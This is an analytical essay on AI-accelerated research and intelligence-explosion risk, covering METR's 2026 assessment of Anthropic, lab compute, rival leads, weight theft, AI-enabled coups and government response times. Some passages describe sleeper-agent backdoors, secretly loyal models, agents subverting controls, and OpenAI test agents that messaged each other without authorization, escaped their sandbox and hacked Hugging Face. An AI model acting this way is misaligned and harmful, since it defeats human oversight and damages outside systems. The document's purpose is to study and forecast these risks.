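If automation arrives suddenly, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20 percent longer if it arrives gradually. The delay is larger because the company's training runs still take 100 days when progress becomes very fast, whereas gradual automation would have let it shorten them along the way. Forethought concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter beforehand or improvements that don't require retraining are large.

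The spreadsheet projects infinite capability in a finite time only if training runs can keep getting shorter. By Ord's theorem, a minimum run length would remove this singularity, but the speed of the takeoff would depend on that minimum. If each run took 30 days and doubled capability, ten runs would raise it about a thousandfold in 300 days. At 100 days per run, the same gain would take nearly three years, unless each run brought a larger gain or the company kept improving its models between runs.

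## What measurements inside AI companies show so far

Models of an intelligence explosion depend on numbers that outsiders can't see, such as how fast a company's unreleased systems are improving and how much of the research AI already does. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published some of these numbers. Anthropic also let METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon tests, look through its records for eleven weeks.

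### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

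Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team wasn't unanimous.

The evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score on which Claude Mythos Preview stood out in April. METR calculated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. Including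 models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A single jump with Mythos Preview can explain the scores of Anthropic's released models. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic used internally and never released, and could date each by when most employees got access. Including these models makes a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that including them raised the estimate of acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who watched only product launches would therefore have seen less acceleration than Anthropic's staff did. However, Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make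 later progress look faster.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this guess very uncertain. Other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was the biggest of them, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

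If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. So AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be otherwise. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, and about 2.1 if it is three times the old one.

Nearly all of this comes from people working with better tools. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more. METR found that AI couldn't yet produce major advances in the core of model training without people, although researchers reported "signs of life". Forethought's feedback loop, in which AI systems do the research, hasn't started yet.

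### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Economists would need similar information to better estimate *r*, the returns to research effort.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Anthropic's reason seems stronger for descriptions of its methods than for a single number such as its yearly rate of algorithmic progress.

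Publishing all the evidence would have let other people try to make sense of it, though it might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

METR's independence also had limits. It worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models itself. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. One METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. Outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust, though none of this suggests that it is wrong.

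Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the company's pace. In April the company said it was "well short" of this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that, in its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The private version of that report was less definite, according to Brinsa. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

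METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in November that it looked as if Anthropic had crossed it. The rough calculation above puts AI's own contribution at about 1.7, short of a doubling, but METR's range includes values above and below two. A threshold of exactly two isn't much use as a warning if the best-informed outsiders can't distinguish a contribution of 1.3 from one of 3.

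### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. People also ask AI for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives the example of a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other.

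In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to define its claims more precisely, and preferably to have a third party run the survey. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

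People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower, partly because they weren't used to it. Such trials have since become harder to run because developers don't want to work without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that 30 to 50 percent of the developers in a newer trial had held back some tasks for this reason. The trial therefore missed the tasks where AI helps most and probably understated the benefit.

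A badly designed survey can also make AI look less useful than it is. Anthropic used such a survey in its February risk report to argue that its models were very unlikely to automate research. In a May review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

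Tests of particular skills avoid some of these problems. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The goal is fixed and a computer can check the result, so this is the kind of research task where AI should do best.

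Anthropic has also tried to test Claude's judgment. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model won 51 percent of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The improvement over those five months is more informative than the 64 percent score itself. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the score doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than the company's researchers.

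A more direct figure is Anthropic's estimate that AI was "leading" 26 percent of its research work in August 2026, though this depends on what counts as leading, and Claude did most of the rating. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the company's internal data and expects Claude to lead its research by mid-2027.

### From faster people to faster progress

"Uplift" is how much more a researcher or company produces with AI tools than without them. A researcher's uplift can differ a lot from the company's. Kwa considers a researcher who spent half the working day on code before AI. If that person now produces eight times as much code but no more of anything else, and the two kinds of work count equally, total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

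This assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, but Kwa found that other assumptions hardly change the answer. If extra code adds little without more thought, researchers would have moved much of their time from coding to thinking, and AI would have had to speed up coding perhaps 23-fold for them to still produce eight times the code. If code can replace other work, they would have spent more time coding, and a smaller speedup would have been enough. In both cases total output rises between 2.7 and 3 times, because the differences in coding speed and time use happen to cancel almost exactly when code output rises about eightfold.

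The bigger uncertainty is how much more work the extra code does. Kwa roughly estimates from the METR trial that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job. If so, the increase in code after adjusting for this is about 4.4-fold, and the researcher's uplift is close to 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his method.

Even a researcher who produces 2.5 times as much doesn't make AI progress 2.5 times as fast, because progress also depends on compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested this conversion:

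overall speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

It has the same form as the formula for combining labor and chips when *σ* is 1, with slightly more weight on labor. The table shows the results for several estimates of uplift, with compute unchanged.

| Source of the estimate | How much more each researcher produces | How much faster AI progress would be |
|---|---|---|
| A METR survey of engineers and researchers | 2× | 1.5× |
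| Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic | 2.5× | 1.7× |
| Kwa's calculation from eight times the code | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| Anthropic's March poll | 4× | 2.1× |
| Anthropic's October polls | 12× | 3.9× |

For progress to double, each researcher would have to produce about 3.5 times as much. Kwa's central estimate is a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's guesses imply the same figure for the part of Anthropic's acceleration that is due to AI. The agreement makes both figures slightly more credible, but it is partly luck, because Kwa used data from the spring and METR was judging October.

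The conversion is least reliable for large uplifts. If researchers and chips are complements, extra labor soon stops helping without more chips, so a 12-fold uplift might add little more than a fourfold one.

Kwa adds that a threshold based on uplift alone leaves out the growth in compute. AI companies' compute has been roughly tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula raises total research input about 1.6-fold a year without any help from AI. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, total research input would grow fivefold, with AI's own contribution accounting for a doubling. Ideas would be harder to find by then, so progress wouldn't be five times as fast, but it could be much faster than the threshold suggests.

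### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whatever it achieves, so eight hours spent on a bug that a person could have fixed in one still count as a full agent-workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

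The median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices the company charges customers. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI points out that it also had much more compute by then. Agents were especially good at fixing problems with the company's research systems. Attendance fell at several teams' regular sessions for helping colleagues with such problems, and one team stopped holding them.

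People still provided most of the direction. Over six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' text. OpenAI nevertheless said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Such a system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

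In November OpenAI published a second set of figures, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents now finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on agents.

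Naam compares OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with what public benchmarks would predict. From benchmark scores, he estimates that the best models on September 1 should have been able to do tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. In the companies' data, he finds that agents could do tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google at the same success rate, so the benchmark estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. When he compares the same models instead of the best available ones, the gap is smaller but still more than thirtyfold.

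Benchmarks mostly contain tidy tasks that a computer can grade, whereas real work is messier. Naam thinks this explains the gap. He also considers the objection that researchers sometimes give agents impossible tasks, which would lower the success rate unfairly. Agents' finishing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks is consistent with their being only 80 percent reliable on 12-minute tasks, because their success rate in real work seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer but isn't very high even for short ones.

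An unreliable agent can still save a lot of time. Suppose it takes ten minutes to give an agent a three-hour task and check the result, and the agent succeeds 46 percent of the time. When it fails, the researcher does the task by hand. On average, the researcher saves 83 minutes of work for ten minutes of effort. But if nobody checked, more than half the results would be wrong, and any agents that used those results would build on the mistakes. The need for checking is a large part of the difference between AI that speeds researchers up and AI that can replace them.

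### Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more compute and to investment in the organization.

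By contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He was using the term loosely, to mean AI that helps build its successors. His interview was published a month later, on November 29, and The News International reported his comments in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

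The two statements can both be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company needs ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. AI could supply much of that extra effort, and so be a major cause of the company's gains, while the trend stayed straight. Still, the steady trend suggests that Google DeepMind hadn't yet seen the kind of acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, unless the two companies' indexes differ too much to compare.

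For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center.

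On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. These are failures of research taste, which would have to improve before AI could run the loop without people. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to distrust the Anthropic figures that rely on Claude as a judge. Epoch AI studies AI but doesn't train leading models, so its tasks may be a poor guide to how well the same systems do at Anthropic or OpenAI, where much of the work is engineering.

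Some tests are also becoming too easy to be useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve quickly. Anthropic's internal benchmarks have the same problem. Once a model gets nearly everything right, further improvement barely raises its score, so an index built on such tests could miss an acceleration when it mattered most.

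### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

A company can double its pace of research without starting an intelligence explosion. The acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in AI raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by 9 percent. Below 15 percent per point, progress can speed up only if companies keep adding researchers and chips or find some other source of gains. After a ten-point rise, which took Anthropic about eight months at its old pace, research would be 2.4 times as productive at the estimated rate, compared with four times at the 15 percent rate.

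METR's estimate measures how fast progress is now, not how much each further improvement adds, so it is little evidence of how close Anthropic is. Finding that out would require measuring uplift repeatedly as models improved. The closest public data is the amount of code merged per person at Anthropic. According to Kwa, this was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. By his square-root conversion, each researcher's uplift went from about 1.6 to 2.4 to 2.8, so it was still rising in the spring of 2026, but by less than in the winter. Three readings of such a crude measure can't show whether the gain per point was growing or shrinking.

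Mowshowitz reads METR's findings as much more alarming. He notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how hard METR looked or what it found. He says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also thinks Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. If AI itself made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast in October, that falls between the two figures, so his claim depends on counting the whole doubling rather than only AI's share.

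Companies already have the data for several better indicators. One is the capital share of research spending, the part that pays for chips and AI use instead of people. It should rise as AI takes over the work, though it would also rise if a company bought more chips for its experiments. OpenAI's November figures include a version of this measure, which compares the cost of its agents with its researchers' pay.

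Another measurement is how researchers spend their time, which OpenAI has also begun to report. This would help test Kwa's conversion. If coding took up half of the day before AI and still does, the simple square-root formula is about right. If it has fallen to a sixth of the day, code and other work are strong complements, and researchers are spending their time on whatever AI can't yet do. As automation advances, the remaining human tasks show which steps still slow the loop.

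Companies could also count subversion incidents, in which AI systems sabotage their work or get around the controls on it. A company might speed up its research by giving agents more freedom and checking them less, which would look like an improvement if the company measured only output.

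## Whether a small group could keep its lead

A company whose AI sped up its own research would still have rivals, and they might soon do the same. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Whoever had one could form what he calls a singleton, a single body that makes the most important decisions for the whole world.

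Bostrom judges whether a lead would last by comparing the length of the takeoff with the gap between the first project and the second. Past gaps have varied a lot. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States, but the first American satellite went up less than four months after Sputnik. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, a four-month lead lets the first project finish before the second has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. A takeoff of several months to two years, the range in most models of a software intelligence explosion, could produce either outcome.

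### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two companies progress at the same pace, with one three months behind the other. The leader then automates its research and moves ten times as fast. Three months later, when the rival reaches the point where the leader sped up, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at today's pace. If the rival now speeds up tenfold too, the gap stops growing but stays at 30 months' worth of progress. At the rate METR's time horizon has been growing, 30 months is about seven doublings, so the leader's AI could do tasks about 125 times as long as the rival's AI could.

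If the rival never speeds up, the gap grows by nine months of progress every month. But the rival will probably have some automation of its own or rent the leader's older models, and even a modest speed-up helps it a great deal.

| Rival's pace before full automation | Time to reach the point where the leader sped up | Leader's advantage by then, in months of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
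| Today's pace | 3 months | 30 |
| Twice today's pace | 6 weeks | 15 |
| Five times today's pace | 18 days | 6 |

A gradual acceleration also widens the gap between the leader and a rival. In Chan and colleagues' example, progress becomes ten times as fast over 17 months. If a rival follows the same path three months later, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the rival's at the start and about 14 times as good at the end, though the rival is still three months behind. Ord thinks self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely for this reason.

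### Who holds the chips

The rival might not follow the same path, because it might have more or fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined.

| Developer | Compute in use, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
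| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

None of the five frontier labs is far ahead of the others. OpenAI had about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute, and all five together probably had less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest probably went to smaller developers, people running open models, and other uses such as choosing what appears in social media feeds.

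The leading companies' share of the world's AI compute is rising. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80 percent in five years. Epoch AI offers this only as a naive illustration. Spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and the two companies can't outgrow the industry for long once they use most of its output.

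OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of this hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. If a group inside OpenAI or Anthropic tried to override everyone else, it would be using other companies' machines, and the owners could cut the power if they realized in time.

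China has far fewer AI chips than the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimated how much power the buildings could use from the cooling units in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate the chips inside. Their estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

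Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site in China will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about the size of the world's largest site in August 2024. Epoch AI found that the record has doubled every seven months since then and changed hands several times. Export controls are a large part of the reason for Horinger's smaller size, since they keep Huawei from buying the best chipmaking equipment. Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*.

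A country's total compute matters less than how much of it one project can use, as the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute. If the two countries together have 90 percent of the world's supply, China has about 11 percent, which is close to OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. By pooling its chips, China could probably match one American company, though not all of them combined. The chips would be spread over many sites, which would make it harder to train one huge model but matter much less for running a million separate AI researchers. As of mid-2026, China hadn't merged its AI projects.

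### How far behind the rivals are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. For each open model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. On December 3, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

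These gaps haven't changed in any clear direction since 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek's R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons instead and found a lag of about 4.4 months. It also found that the length of task open models can do has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates lasted, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla campaigns for open software, and trends this short often break, but there is no sign in these figures that the leaders are pulling away.

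Wang puts Chinese developers six to nine months behind, two or three times Raschka's figure. He may be counting models that American companies haven't released. Raschka notes that companies may reach a score with private models well before the public sees it. That is also true of the developers who are behind, so the public gap understates the real one only if the leader waits longer to release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Fable 5.1 when its weights came out. If Anthropic had been using Fable 5.1 internally for 60 days before release, and Moonshot had been using its own model for 20, the real gap was 104 days. During a fast takeoff the leader would have more reason to hold its models back, so the public gap would become less accurate at the time governments needed to know the real one.

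The leader's closest rival is probably another American company. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in the same month with roughly equal scores on Epoch AI's index, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has close to a three-month lead in released models.

Matching the leader's model doesn't let a rival run as many copies of it, however. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls hold back a whole industry more than they stop a single training run. A Chinese company might gather enough chips to train a model as good as the American leader's and still be able to run only a tenth as many copies. The difference would hardly show in benchmark scores, but it would matter a great deal once the copies were doing the research.

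### Copying and theft

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies stay close to the frontier partly by distilling American models. It wants the government to disrupt this and tighten controls on chips, and it has a commercial interest in both measures.

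Distillation only works on a model that outsiders can use. A company could prevent it by keeping its best system for its own research, but would lose the revenue from selling access. Employees who changed jobs would still take ideas with them, and a rival that learned only that an approach had worked would know to pursue it.

Rivals can steal unreleased models too, as China does with Agent-2 in the scenario *AI 2027*. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a bank card. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery.

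A thief who copies the leader's model but has fewer chips soon falls behind again. If the leader's AI makes progress at ten times today's pace and the thief's at five times, the gap starts at zero and grows each month by five months of progress at today's pace. After six months the gap is 30 months, so the thief would have to keep stealing newer models to keep up.

The Soviet nuclear program is a fair precedent for a rival catching up through theft. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The Soviet Union still didn't test it until 1949, largely because it had to build reactors and produce the plutonium. The need for chips may similarly slow a rival that steals an AI system, though a rival today would already have some chips.

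### From better software to power

Even a very large lead in software might not be decisive. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years but didn't come to dominate the world. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and few Americans wanted another war.

Anything that has to be manufactured also takes time. Ford's Willow Run plant had the full support of a wartime government and still took about three years from groundbreaking to reach its target of one bomber an hour. AI could speed up the design of a factory and perhaps its construction, but Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, new supply chains for specialized materials and regulation might keep even superhuman AI from accelerating technology much. Meanwhile, rivals would be catching up or stealing the group's technology. A group that wanted to override all rivals would also have to deal with several countries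 that keep nuclear missiles on submarines so that no surprise attack can disarm them.

The people who worry most about a decisive advantage usually have in mind methods that don't need factories. For example, a group with far better AI might break into other countries' military networks or use the AI to persuade a few key officials. Chan and colleagues cite cyberspace as one area where a modest military lead could become decisive. We don't know how much damage superhuman hacking could do to a country that disconnected its most important systems, and the answer matters more here than another estimate of how fast software can improve.

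The chance for others to react also carries a risk. If a government believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival will be unbeatable in six months, it has a reason to attack now or threaten to. Chan and colleagues list this among the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

### AI-enabled coups

A group that wants to control one country doesn't have to defeat the others, and it may be able to use the army that country already has. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people seize power, even in an established democracy. They have in mind heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

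A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament, but the unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Officials can also refuse illegal orders, and engineers can resign or talk to a journalist. If AI systems could do these jobs and obeyed whoever was in charge, a president could replace reluctant officers with them and would need only a few people to cooperate.

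Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about secret loyalties, where someone who controls a company's training process trains its AI to behave normally in every test while serving that person's interests. If that AI then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and a government might eventually install one of those successors in its weapons. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that part of this is possible. They trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. But responding to a year in the prompt is much simpler than planning a coup and choosing when to start it.

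A fast takeoff could lead to their third concern, exclusive access. If many groups have equally good AI, a plotter's opponents can use theirs to look for hidden loyalties, defend their networks and work out what the plotter is doing. If one company's software is 30 months ahead, its leaders might be the only people in the world with an AI that good at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Even inside the company, access might be limited to a few executives, who could use a version without the usual restrictions and without anyone else seeing what they asked it. So Davidson and his coauthors want several independent groups to have access to the strongest systems.

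The argument depends on how much a state has automated. An army made up mostly of human soldiers can still refuse to take part in a coup. Developers can also train AI to refuse to help with one, which would restore some of the check that human staff provided, though the people this training is meant to stop are also the ones best placed to remove it. I expect the danger to be greatest if a government automates its forces in a hurry, during a race, with software from a single supplier.

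### How many people it takes

Staff at AI companies currently have real power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and no one could have run the company without them. Altman was back within five days. The employees were supporting him against the board that was supposed to supervise him, so staff don't always act as a check on a company's leader.

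How soon that changes depends on how much of the research still needs people. Chan and colleagues report that AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. The table describes a hypothetical company that started with 3,000 researchers and in which people do their remaining share of the research no faster than before.

| Share of the research AI does | People needed at today's pace | People needed at ten times today's pace |
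|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2,220 | 22,200 |
| 90% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 99% | 30 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 30 |

At 90 percent automation, a company with 3,000 researchers would still need all of them to move ten times as fast. For 30 people to work at that speed, AI would have to do 99.9 percent of the work. Companies have also been using AI to do more research, not to do the same amount with fewer people. A group that small is therefore unlikely to do the work alone until very late in the process.

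A small group could be in charge while it still depends on a large staff. The technicians who replace failed chips don't need to know what the chips are running, and neither do the salespeople or most of the engineers. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain still has its full staff when it keeps the abilities of its AI, Agent-2, secret from nearly all of them. Most of the employees could still stop the work by walking out together, but they wouldn't know they had a reason to.

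## Whether governments and outside overseers could respond in time

People outside the company would know even less than its employees. To slow a runaway project, someone would have to notice that research had sped up, check the evidence, decide what to do and act. In an example by Chan and colleagues, automated research eventually makes a year's progress at today's pace in about five weeks. Governments seldom complete even one of these steps that quickly.

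Companies and governments took each step in the table in 2026, for other reasons. The table shows how long each step took and how much progress AI would have made in that time at the faster pace.

| Step | Example | Time taken | Progress at the faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | From the first unauthorized message between OpenAI's agents to the alert that exposed them | 68 days | 1.9 years |
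| Verify | From METR's first day at Anthropic to its published assessment | 85 days | 2.4 years |
| Decide | From OpenAI's admission that its agents had hacked another company to California's lawsuit | 118 days | 3.4 years |
| Act | From the signing of a White House accord to its deadline for hiring auditors | 93 days | 2.7 years |

Done one after another, these steps would take a year, during which AI would make about ten years' progress. Officials would presumably hurry in an emergency. They would also have some warning, because in the same example research takes about seven and a half months to go from twice today's pace to ten times. But a year-long response would still come too late, even if someone noticed the doubling at once.

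Preparation could save a lot of time. Suppose monitoring software flagged a problem within a day, auditors already inside the company confirmed it in a week, and officials took four days to order and enforce a pause they had already planned. The response would take 12 days, during which AI would make about four months' worth of progress at the faster pace. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

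### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorized message between agents to May 12. In late May, one team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. But the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered. They fixed the problem they had found, and the tests resumed.

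Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents attacked outside systems from July 9 to July 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own AI was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19. The company connected its agents to the attack on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI and outside investigators published full reports on August 26, just over five weeks after the company's admission.

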